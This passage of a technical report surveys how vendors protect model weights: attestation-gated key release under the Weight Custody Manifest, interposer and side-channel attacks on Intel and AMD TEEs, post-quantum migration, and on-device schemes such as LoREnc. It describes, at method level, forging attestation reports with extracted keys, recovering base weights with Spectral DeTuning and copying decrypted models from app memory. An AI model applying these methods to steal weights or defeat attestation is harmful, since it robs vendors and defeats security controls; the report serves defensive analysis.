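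The key release works much like the one in Li and colleagues' experiment, except that a broker checks the attestation on the vendor's behalf and compares the software's measurement with the manifest's list. For each launch, the machine creates a one-time public key and includes it in the attestation. The broker uses that key to encrypt the model key so that only that machine can read it. A leaked long-lived TLS key should therefore not be enough to steal the model key, though it would probably defeat Li and colleagues' service.

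A WCM broker must also "pin" the identity of the approved manifest in advance. Otherwise a dishonest customer could write its own manifest, approve altered software in it and sign it with its own keys. Those signatures would be mathematically valid, but a broker that had pinned the approved manifest would reject the customer's version.

NVIDIA documents a similar arrangement for its own confidential computing hardware. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among four parties and lists what each should not be able to reach:

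| Party | Main responsibility | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Approved software, encrypted weights and the policy for the model key | The customer's infrastructure, data stores or platform logs |
| Data owner | Rules on which data may enter and what the service may log | Plaintext weights, model keys or model internals |
| Platform operator | Machines, storage, networking and monitoring | Plaintext weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
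| Confidential computing software provider | Attestation tools and correct enforcement of key release | Production model keys, unless it runs the key-release service |

A customer that runs the model in its own data centre is both the data owner and the platform operator. Its administrators can restart the machine, move it or unplug it, but they shouldn't be able to read the weights.

### An approved measurement and a changed one

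OPAQUE's public example shows the broker's decision in a few steps:

1. The program creates a manifest for a closed model and signs it with a builder's key and a custodian's key.
2. It verifies both signatures and pins the manifest at the broker.
3. A simulated machine requests a challenge and reports the approved measurement. The broker releases the key.
4. The program requests a new challenge and reports a different measurement, as a modified serving program would produce. The broker refuses.

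Siddique ran the example with version 0.28.2 of the software kit. The stated reason for the refusal was "measurement not in accepted_measurements". The manifest stayed the same throughout, so only the reported measurement changed the outcome.

The broker refused the modified software because nobody had put it on the list, not because it had determined that the software was dangerous. It would also refuse an urgent security fix until the builder and custodian approved its measurement, as with the boot update in Li and colleagues' test. The vendor should also remove the measurements of old versions with known flaws, since a customer could otherwise keep running a version that leaks the weights.

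The example runs the broker and the simulated machine in one ordinary Python process. It uses made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and it loads no model. It tests the release rule, but not the encrypted delivery of the key or the secrecy the hardware is meant to provide.

### Permission that expires

In Li and colleagues' design, an owner couldn't take the adapter back from a running service after releasing the key. WCM requires the program that serves the model to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the program misses a renewal, it must stop answering requests and wipe the model key from memory.

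The renewal interval limits how long a customer can keep using a model after the vendor withdraws permission. With a 24-hour interval, a customer that renewed just before the withdrawal could continue for almost a day. With a one-hour interval, it would have to stop within an hour, but each machine would need at least 24 successful renewals a day, and a broker outage of little more than an hour could stop every copy of the model. A vendor that mostly fears a slow contract dispute can use a long interval. A short interval gives only limited protection against theft, because a thief who has already copied the plaintext weights never has to renew.

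Renewal also requires a clock that the customer can't slow down. The customer controls the machine, so a program that relied on the machine's ordinary clock might never detect that its permission had expired. Siddique leaves it to the teams that deploy WCM to provide a suitable time source and to connect the expiry rule to the software that answers requests.

Under WCM, the vendor can retire a model by declining to renew permission, even though the customer owns the hardware. With conventional software installed on its own machines, a customer can often keep using an old version after the vendor stops supporting it. Customers that leave a hosted service to avoid sudden retirements, like the one OpenAI announced for GPT-4.1, would still need a promise of continued access in their contract.

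### Adapters trained on a protected base model

WCM's tests also cover "derivative lineage", the record of which models derive from others. Suppose an insurer runs a vendor's closed model under WCM and wants to train an adapter for it on claims files. Training needs the base weights in plaintext, so it has to happen inside the TEE, using software on the vendor's list. The insurer can keep a copy of its adapter only if that software can save one outside the TEE.

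Such a save function is a risk to the vendor. If the insurer could supply its own training code, that code could write pieces of the base model into files labelled as adapters. At the sizes given earlier for Qwen3-8B, about 190 adapter files of 87 MB could hold the 16.4 GB model. The vendor would have to approve the training code and would probably want to limit the size and number of adapters that leave the TEE.

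Once the adapter exists, the insurer can stop the combined model from running by withholding the adapter's key, and the vendor can do the same by withholding the base model's key. Lineage records therefore add little to the vendor's power in this case.

Parent records matter more for a merged model. Merging produces a new file with a new fingerprint, so a manifest for the original weights wouldn't identify it, even though the file contains nearly everything the vendor wanted to protect. A record of its parent would let a broker apply the parent's conditions to the merged model, including any expiry date. The vendor would then control every use of a file that the insurer helped create, so an insurer that wants the option to leave should keep its adapter separate.

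It should also keep the adapter's key away from the vendor's broker, because a broker that can release the key may also be able to decrypt an adapter trained on claims files. The insurer could run a second broker that releases the adapter's key to the same TEE after its own check, much as the adapter's owner does in Li and colleagues' design.

A lineage record is evidence of a model's origin, but it doesn't establish who owns the model. The contract has to state whether the vendor may inspect the adapter, charge for its use or forbid the insurer from sharing it. The record also exists only if someone creates it, and a thief with the plaintext base weights can train derived models without registering them.

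### Ninety-one tests and OPAQUE's hardware runs

The reference software passes all 91 tests in the public suite. Pogorelec reports 32 tests at the first of four levels, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. Siddique lists four subjects: manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and lineage. If the levels follow that order, 69 of the 91 tests concern signatures and key release, and only 22 concern the renewal and lineage rules that distinguish WCM from a single key release.

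All 91 tests use synthetic evidence. The simulated processor attestation reports trace back to invented certificates instead of Intel's or AMD's. The suite doesn't verify GPU signatures, which is a large gap because most closed models that vendors would want to protect this way need GPUs. In his article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Siddique calls the run a self-test rather than independent certification. Passing it shows that the reference code follows its own rules on the cases its designers chose.

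OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on real hardware, using an Nvidia H100 GPU and separate AMD and Intel confidential servers on Azure and Google Cloud. These runs are better evidence that the protocol can work, but the company that designed it also ran the tests. A vendor would still have to test the exact machines its customer plans to use.

OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps anyone confirm that a distributed program matches its published source code. It doesn't show that the code is secure or that the standard has a second implementation, since both builds used the same code.

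On real hardware, an attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can sign false attestation reports that the broker can't distinguish from genuine ones. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and cites published research on physical attacks. The limit is more serious for WCM than for most cloud services because the customer, whom WCM is meant to restrain, may have the machine in its own building.

### Objections to the design

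**Approved software can still export the weights.** Siddique accepts this and says reviewers must look for any path the program could release plaintext weights or keys through. NVIDIA's design is meant to leave fewer such paths. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the model provider builds the serving software without unnecessary packages and disables interactive administrator access. Any emergency access needs separate approval.

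The customer, in turn, worries that software approved by the vendor might send out the customer's records. Unlike a customer of a hosted service, this customer controls the network, so it can block every outgoing connection except the one to the broker. It can also limit how much data that connection may carry, since renewal messages can be small.

**Nobody can easily prove that the program wiped its memory.** A program can mark its permission as expired while the key remains in memory, and software libraries may have made further copies. Siddique concedes that a status change in the Python code doesn't prove that a production system has erased anything. Wiping the key doesn't remove the weights that the program has already decrypted, so the program must also clear those from the processor's and GPU's memory. Shutting down the whole virtual machine is probably safer than relying on the program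 to find every copy. Until the machine shuts down, a working TEE still hides any remaining keys and weights from the customer's administrators, so the greater danger is a faulty program that keeps answering requests after its permission expires.

**The customer loses service when the broker refuses.** This is partly deliberate. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* similarly tells implementers to make their systems "fail closed", which means withholding the key when attestation fails. Releasing keys during an outage would give attackers a reason to cause one. Siddique acknowledges that renewal affects ordinary operations and recommends that every check have explicit settings and a visible failure path, so staff can see why the broker refused. That shortens an outage but doesn't prevent it. A bank or hospital would also need a backup broker, early approval of software updates and a renewal interval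 longer than the outages it expects. It should ask the vendor to give notice before refusing a renewal for commercial reasons.

### Adoption after OPAQUE's sale

As of early December 2026, no other organisation appears to have published an implementation of WCM. Siddique ends with a section on why an open format needs independent implementations. A second team working only from the specification would find ambiguities that the original team's tests can miss. The specification has also not yet reached version 1.0, so early adopters may have to change their software.

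OPAQUE's future adds to the uncertainty. On 14 October, about five weeks after Pogorelec's article, LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) reported that Anthropic would absorb the company's technology and teams to strengthen the security of AI agents. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) described the deal as an acquisition, and *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026) reported that OPAQUE is moving to close its business.

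Anthropic has an obvious use for technology that protects a vendor's weights on other companies' machines, and it has more money than a start-up to finish the work. But competing vendors may hesitate to depend on a standard whose author now belongs to a rival. They could continue the open specification themselves or build on NVIDIA's design, which covers the same basic key release. A shared format would most help customers who run models from several vendors, since each vendor might otherwise require its own broker, approval process and renewal rules.

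## Attacks on the hardware and cryptography that encryption relies on

Any system that releases a decryption key after attestation assumes that the processor can keep its secrets from whoever has the machine, and that nobody can break the underlying cryptography. In 2025 researchers showed that the first assumption can fail against equipment costing less than $1,000. The second still holds for the methods in common use, but US security agencies want some of them replaced quickly.

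### Reading memory through a cheap circuit board

A server's processor encrypts a TEE's data before storing it in memory modules. Someone who can open the server can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot, and then observe or alter the traffic. Researchers published three such attacks in autumn 2025: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

The attacks exploit a trade-off in how current server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is identical both times. An observer who can't decrypt the data directly can still learn which ciphertexts stand for which values. Intel (2025) explains that WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, compiled a dictionary of these matches for SGX, Intel's older TEE. Battering RAM interferes more actively, using an interposer that makes several addresses lead to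 the same place in memory. This let the researchers read and write data that SGX was supposed to protect.

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the interposer costs under 50 euros and the attack leaves no trace. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000, and the higher figure is probably for WireTap.

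Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use. They built their interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel, and the attack takes about three minutes.

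Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel server that had all of Intel's current security updates. That key certifies every attestation report the processor issues, for both SGX and TDX. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted only a signing key belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine. The difference comes partly from where the keys are stored. Sakurai notes that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe them.

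*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another attack on AMD's attestation keys. It needs only software and targets EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The attack runs unauthorised code on the chip's built-in security processor and reads the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. With that seed, an attacker should be able to sign reports that describe a fully updated machine, whatever the real machine is running.

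| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Processors affected | What researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | The server's motherboard | Up to about $1,000 | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The server's motherboard and its kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | SGX and TDX attestation key; a program's signing key on AMD |
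| EPYC Milan attack (2026) | Software on the server | No special hardware | AMD EPYC Milan | Seed of the attestation keys |

### What Intel and AMD promise

AMD and Intel both say that their products do not guarantee protection against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel does not plan to assign CVE numbers to WireTap or Battering RAM, and points out that it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer processors.

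Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so it can't solve the problem. Intel offers an integrity check on its 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that helps against attacks that redirect memory addresses, such as Battering RAM, but it doesn't stop an interposer that only records memory traffic.

Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. For servers, Intel gave up this stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte. Qwen3-8B's weights take up 16.4 GB, about 32 times the old limit, so a language model needs the kind of TEE that is easier to attack.

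Intel and AMD are entitled to set these limits, but the limits exclude one of the main uses that other companies now propose for the technology, which is protecting encrypted model weights that a vendor ships to a customer's premises. Such a vendor wants protection from anyone with physical access to the hardware.

### How a false machine receives a real key

Suppose an insurer runs a vendor's closed model in its own data centre under the Weight Custody Manifest, and a dishonest administrator wants the plaintext weights. The administrator extracts the attestation key from one of the insurer's servers. The administrator can then use an ordinary computer without a TEE to request the model key from the vendor's key broker, presenting a report signed with the stolen key.

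The broker accepts the report because the signature traces back to Intel, the processor is listed as updated, and the software measurement matches the approved list, from which the administrator copied it. The report also contains the ordinary computer's public key, so the broker encrypts the model key for that computer. The administrator can then decrypt the model weights, which are already on the insurer's disks in encrypted form.

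The safeguards described earlier against relayed reports don't help, because the attacker forges this report rather than relaying a genuine one. If the verifier sends a fresh challenge, the attacker can sign a new false report in response. Requiring evidence from the GPU may not help either. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer, while their own workload ran without protection.

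Extracting one key can also expose many secrets. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, shared a single master key among all the machines that validated its transactions. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking one machine. A vendor should therefore give each customer a copy of its model encrypted with a different key, so that a key taken from one site can't decrypt files stolen from another. Every copy still contains the same weights, so decrypting any one of them exposes the model.

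### Guarded data centres and hardware in the thief's hands

The attacks are worst for a vendor whose closed model runs on the customer's premises, where the customer also controls the kernel and can practise on a spare server.

A large cloud provider's data centre is a much harder target. An attacker needs access to the right server and control of its kernel, without guards or colleagues noticing. KU Leuven gives maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as examples of how this could still happen. RAND's higher security levels cover attackers with that kind of access.

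| Arrangement | Who can reach the hardware | What a stolen attestation key could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the customer's premises | The customer | The vendor's base weights |
| Private adapter in a rented TEE | The cloud provider's staff | The adapter, if its owner accepts a false machine |
| Hosted model in a TEE, such as Cohere's Model Vault | The host's staff | Prompts sent to a false machine |
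| Model on Amazon Bedrock under a customer's key | AWS's staff | Nothing more, since the customer's key does not depend on attestation |
| Open model on the deployer's own machines | The deployer | Little, unless the deployer uses attestation to guard against its own staff |

Data-centre guards protect only the machines inside the building. In Li and colleagues' experiment, someone who controlled the network could redirect the adapter owner's connection to a computer in a garage, which would reply with an attestation report signed with a stolen key. Attestation alone doesn't show who has the machine, so the owner might believe it was sending its own key to Google's data centre in Singapore.

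### Checking who has the machine

A verifier can detect a report forged with a stolen attestation key by checking which processor signed it. Every processor with one of the major TEEs has a unique identifier. In Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs the machines issues a certificate for each processor's identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report. A thief who has extracted a key from their own server can forge the rest of the report, but the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the thief's processor, which the organisation hasn't certified. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds.

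Intel and AMD offer similar checks. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner vouch for its Intel machines, and AMD can issue attestation keys that identify a particular cloud provider. TEE Anchor covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although Sakurai had to test the Arm version on an emulator. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors.

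Such a certificate is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issues it. A hospital could use one to confirm that its adapter is going to Google, but a vendor gains little from an insurer's certificate that the insurer has the machine. The vendor would need the hardware to be in a data centre run by someone it trusts, or in a sealed cabinet that detects tampering.

The attack on EPYC Milan also weakens the check. An administrator who controls a server's software could extract the seed without opening the case, and the keys derived from it would belong to a processor on the approved list. The organisation would have to notice the extraction and revoke that processor's certificate. Sakurai's design at least lets it revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

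### TDXdown and TDXploit

Two side-channel attacks on Intel TDX also run from the host's software, for example by observing which parts of the processor's cache a program uses. In the basic technique, called single-stepping, the host interrupts the protected virtual machine after every instruction and looks for traces.

TDX has a countermeasure, but *TDXdown* describes a way around it. A second technique works even while the countermeasure is active, by counting the instructions the virtual machine executes. It allowed a complete attack on wolfSSL, a cryptographic library whose running time varied slightly with the secret it was processing. Intel accepted in its reply, *TDXDown* (2024), that the first technique defeats the purpose of the countermeasure, which it considers a secondary defence.

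Intel then strengthened TDX and stopped all the single-stepping attacks known at the time. In *TDXploit*, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues found another way to single-step and recovered keys and one-time-password secrets from software inside TDX.

Both attacks threaten short secrets such as encryption keys, and an attacker who recovers a 256-bit key can decrypt the whole file of model weights. Neither attack copies the weights out of memory, and timing reveals little about them because matrix multiplication takes nearly the same steps whatever numbers the matrices contain. In Li and colleagues' service, a leaked TLS key would also let an attacker impersonate the service. They list TDXdown and TDXploit among the risks that attestation doesn't cover, and warn that memory access patterns could also reveal something about the prompts. A deployer can reduce the risk by requiring the latest TDX software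 and using cryptographic libraries whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

### The agencies' statement of 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber policy office said in a joint statement that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some of the cryptography in use today. The agencies said the discoveries pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

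The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It listed several cryptographic methods to find and remove, including some that protect websites and signed software. It does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them, and none is currently approved for these networks. For systems that can't switch yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

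According to *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026), the agencies did not name the companies or the affected algorithms. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported a faster transition in their own statement. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

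The statement confused many people. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Their view seems right for someone protecting a model. Nothing published so far justifies taking an encrypted adapter offline, but outsiders cannot assess unpublished discoveries.

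### Anthropic's result on lattices

Two days before the agencies' statement, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack some lattice problems, which are mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. The attack exploits the extra algebraic structure that makes some lattices more efficient to use. The main American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices with this kind of structure.

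Anthropic shared its work on lattice cryptography with the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, which gave its view in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). According to CIRG, the attack needs a large quantum computer. Even with one, breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which is much slower than the best attacks already known.

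The result matters because, for certain lattice problems, making each structured piece larger adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. Stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA use more pieces of the same size instead. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but it's unclear whether the improved attacks will work at the sizes people use. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better attack on lattice systems without the extra structure.

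It was unclear whether the agencies had this work in mind. The NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. CIRG recommends continuing to adopt them because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the older methods they replace.

### The cryptography around one stored model

The risk that quantum computers pose to a model depends on which kind of cryptography protects it at each point. Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Public-key methods use a pair of keys, one of which can be public, so that two machines with no shared secret can agree on one over an open network. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the most widely used public-key methods. It would have much less effect on AES-256, which is symmetric, because the best general quantum attack would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

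| Layer | Typical method | Public-key? | If someone breaks the method later |
|---|---|---|---|
| File encryption | AES-256-GCM | No | Stolen encrypted files become readable |
| Key wrapping | AES inside a cloud KMS; a public key when a broker sends a model key to a TEE | Sometimes | Stolen wrapped keys reveal the data keys |
| Network key exchange | Elliptic curves in TLS, increasingly combined with ML-KEM | Yes | Recorded connections become readable |
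| Attestation signatures | Elliptic curves | Yes | Attackers can forge new reports, but old ones reveal no weights |

An adapter that a hospital keeps in a cloud bucket under a symmetric master key is therefore well protected at rest. The weak point is the network. When a server asks the KMS to unwrap the data key, the KMS returns the plaintext key over a TLS connection, which probably began with a public-key exchange. In Li and colleagues' design, the adapter owner sends a 256-bit key in the same way.

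### What recorded traffic could reveal

The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can decrypt it. Someone who records the connection that carries a data key and has a copy of the encrypted adapter could decrypt the adapter years later. If the storage service decrypts the file before sending it, as Amazon S3 does, the recording alone is enough because it contains the adapter.

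An attacker could easily store the recorded traffic, since a million downloads the size of the 87 MB adapter would fit in 87 terabytes. Recording the right connection is harder, because traffic between a bucket and a server in the same cloud may never leave the provider's network. An engineer working on a laptop at home, however, downloads the adapter over the public internet. On Bedrock the bank never downloads its fine-tuned weights, so a recording of its traffic would contain training files, prompts and answers instead.

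Such recordings are most dangerous for adapters trained on patient notes, which stay sensitive long after the model is obsolete. The NSA warned in 2023 that later decryption could be especially damaging to information that must stay secret for a long time. If a hospital must protect its notes for 30 years and replaces its last vulnerable connection in 2030, a recording made that year must stay unreadable until 2060.

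As with a stolen file, re-encrypting the adapter later doesn't protect recordings that already exist, which is why the network deserves attention first.

### Moving to post-quantum methods

For network connections, the usual first step is a hybrid key exchange that combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. CIRG encourages hybrids and advises users to choose the highest security level their application can support. A quantum computer that broke the elliptic curve would leave ML-KEM as the only protection, which is a concern for data that must stay secret for decades. A second post-quantum method based on different mathematics would protect such data better, and CIRG wants standards bodies to approve more of these methods.

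The deployer should check every part of the route, including the engineer's download tool, the connection to the KMS and any proxy for an external key store. A modern connection from the office to the cloud does not protect traffic on an older connection between the cloud and the hospital's own key manager. Files encrypted with AES-256 can stay as they are, but the deployer should look for data keys wrapped with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, for instance to send an adapter to a partner.

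Signatures are less urgent because a future forgery cannot change past events. They still have to be replaced before attackers can forge them, or a fake machine could pass attestation without the attacker needing an interposer. A June 2026 executive order follows the same priority, requiring US agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031, with everything else done by 2035. Google has set an earlier target of 2029. None of these dates binds a private hospital or bank, but they indicate when suppliers are likely to be ready.

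CIRG and the NSA both recommend systems in which an organisation can replace one algorithm without rebuilding the rest. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this crypto agility. The deployer can record each stored model's encryption and signature methods in its registry entry, to help find every affected file when a method weakens. The signing keys inside processors are much harder to replace. The NSA warns that equipment bought without post-quantum protection may need costly replacement, so a company ordering servers for confidential computing should ask whether their attestation signatures can change during the servers' lifetime.

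## Protecting weights on phones and other devices with LoREnc

A model that runs on a phone works offline, responds quickly and keeps the user's data on the device. But everyone who installs the app gets a copy of the weights. The phone's owner can search its storage and, with administrator access, read the memory of a running app. Encrypting the model file doesn't stop the owner from copying the weights once the app has decrypted them.

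### Models taken from Android apps

For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) left them unencrypted, so anyone could unpack the app and copy the models.

The researchers then attacked encrypted models by running the apps on their own phones with Frida, a free tool that inserts code into a running program. They usually copied the model from memory just before the app released that memory. They extracted 18 of the 29 models they managed to start. Because many apps used the same commercial models, these extractions affected 347 apps. One loan app encrypted its models twice but still loaded them as plaintext.

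The sample was small, partly because many apps required a local phone number or bank account. Later tools automated much of the work. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a tool called DeMistify could run 82.73% of the tested models outside their original apps. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences on mobile devices, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) still consider extraction far from trivial when developers use their own encryption and file formats.

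Even large companies sometimes leave models exposed. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes recovering a model from SafetyCore, Google's Android component for detecting sensitive images, by examining its files.

The models that Sun and colleagues extracted were mostly for tasks such as face recognition, and none was larger than 20 MB. Phones can now run language models that take up gigabytes, so a vendor has more to lose.

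### Spectral DeTuning

Releasing several fine-tuned versions of a secret base model can also expose its weights. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that an attacker with enough merged models can recover the base model using a method they called Spectral DeTuning.

Suppose a vendor keeps its base model secret but releases merged versions for coding, translation and other tasks. For each layer, the weight matrix of version i is

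W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where W is the same in every version and Mᵢ is that version's low-rank correction. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Average the merged matrices to get a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each merged matrix, and keep only the strongest r components of the difference as an estimate of Mᵢ.
3. Subtract these estimates from the merged matrices and average the results to get a better guess at W.
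4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops improving.

The attacker needs no training data and never has to run the model. The rank r doesn't have to be public, because the attacker can work it out from the differences between pairs of merged matrices.

Horwitz and colleagues recovered Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, almost exactly from five adapters on a public website. Mistral-7B, a language model, required 8 to 12 fine-tuned versions, and the calculation finished in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs. They were mainly concerned about safety, since a company might release only versions trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the attack would recover the model from before that training. The attack also threatens confidentiality, because an attacker who knows W can subtract it from each merged matrix to get the adapter. The researchers knew of no defence at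 the time.

### How LoREnc divides a model

In May 2026, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues at Samsung proposed a defence called *LoREnc* (Low-Rank Encryption). It removes the most important part of each protected weight matrix and restores it only when an authorised adapter is in use. The vendor does not have to retrain anything.

The method relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The vendor adds up the few strongest patterns, usually four, to form a matrix L, and subtracts it from the original weights:

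W̃ = W − L

The phone stores W̃, which is as large as W but produces useless output. An authorised adapter has to supply the missing part, L, as well as its usual correction, BA. The vendor decomposes L + BA and splits the result in two. The strongest patterns become a restoration key, a pair of thin matrices K_B and K_A that belongs in the phone's secure hardware. The remaining patterns form B′A′, an adapter that has the same rank as the original and is kept in ordinary storage. The vendor also scrambles B′ and A′ with a random rotation that leaves their product unchanged, so that they look more like an ordinary adapter.

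With the key, the phone can compute with the complete model:

W̃ + B′A′ + K_B K_A = W + BA

Despite its name, LoREnc does not produce ciphertext. The stored files contain readable weights with a part missing.

### A two-by-two example

The whole process can be worked by hand for a 2×2 matrix, removing one pattern. Let W have rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), so its singular values are 4 and 2. The adapter has rank 1, with B the column (2, −1) and A the row (2, −1).

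| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, W | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | Vendor |
| Strongest pattern, L | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | Vendor |
| Stored base model, W̃ = W − L | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | Phone storage |
| Original adapter, BA | 4, −2 | −2, 1 | Vendor |
| Adapter plus missing part, L + BA | 6, 0 | 0, 3 | Vendor |
| Restoration key, K_B K_A | 6, 0 | 0, 0 | Secure hardware |
| Stored adapter, B′A′ | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | Phone storage |

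Adding the stored base model, the stored adapter and the key gives the matrix with rows (7, −1) and (−1, 4), which equals W + BA.

A thief without the key has only W̃ and the stored adapter. For the input (1, 1), the original base model gives (4, 4), but W̃ gives (0, 0). For the input (1, −1), both give (2, −2). Removing the strongest pattern reduces the model's response to zero in one direction and leaves the other unchanged. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, removing four patterns leaves up to 996 intact.

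### Collapse without the key, recovery with it

Ahn and colleagues ran most of their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with five adapters. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, was 0.267 for the original base model. It fell to 0.118 after they removed four patterns from each protected matrix, and the images became meaningless. With the keys, each adapted model matched its original performance, apart from tiny rounding errors. The base model on its own stayed broken even for authorised users, who can run only the adapted versions.

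Two language models showed the same pattern. Without the keys, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 120 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for Llama 3, and GPT-2 began repeating a single word. The keys restored perplexity to its original value.

For Stable Diffusion, LoREnc added 0.19% to the number of weights, 0.40% to the arithmetic and 0.22% to the running time on a Samsung Galaxy Fold 4. The researchers timed only the middle block of the image-generating network because the phone didn't have enough memory for the whole network.

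The overhead is low only when few patterns are removed. Removing 16 instead of four made the phone take 19% longer, although the arithmetic grew by only 1.6%. Some models may need 16. After Ahn and colleagues removed four patterns from Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator suited to phones, it still produced recognisable dogs and aeroplanes. Its images collapsed completely only when they removed 16. They didn't time Sana on a phone, so the under-1% figure may not apply to the kind of model most likely to run on phones.

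This result also undermines the paper's claim that LoREnc mathematically guarantees collapse. The proof shows that removing the strongest patterns changes the weights more than removing the same number of weaker ones, which doesn't establish that the output becomes useless or that an attacker can't repair the model.

### Repairing the model by retraining

An attacker who has W̃ can try to retrain it. Ahn and colleagues simulated this attack with sets of up to 100,000 images, going through each set once, and compared LoREnc with NNSplitter, an earlier method that alters a small number of individual weights. The table shows the resulting CLIP scores; the original model scored 0.267.

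| Training images | NNSplitter | LoREnc, 4 patterns removed | LoREnc, 64 patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 0.240 | 0.137 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.267 | 0.159 | 0.135 |
| 10,000 | 0.267 | 0.211 | 0.169 |
| 100,000 | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.187 |

LoREnc did much better than NNSplitter, which lost all its protection after the attacker trained on 1,000 images. But with 100,000 images, the attacker regained about three quarters of the score that LoREnc had removed. Ahn and colleagues describe the result as far below the original, though a thief might still find it good enough. The thief could also train for longer or on more data, since public collections contain billions of captioned images. Removing 64 patterns held the score to 0.187 but made the phone 28% slower.

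### What an authorised phone gives away

Ahn and colleagues claim practical resistance to certain attacks, not cryptographic security. They assume that the restoration keys stay secret, and they exclude key leaks and physical attacks. That assumption is reasonable if a thief has copied only the stored files, but much weaker if the attacker owns the phone and is allowed to use the model.

In their design, an authorised user's software fetches the keys from secure hardware and uses them during each calculation. The complete matrix W + BA need not be in memory at once, but the software has access to all its parts. A device owner who can inspect that software could copy the parts and add them together, much as Sun and colleagues copied decrypted models.

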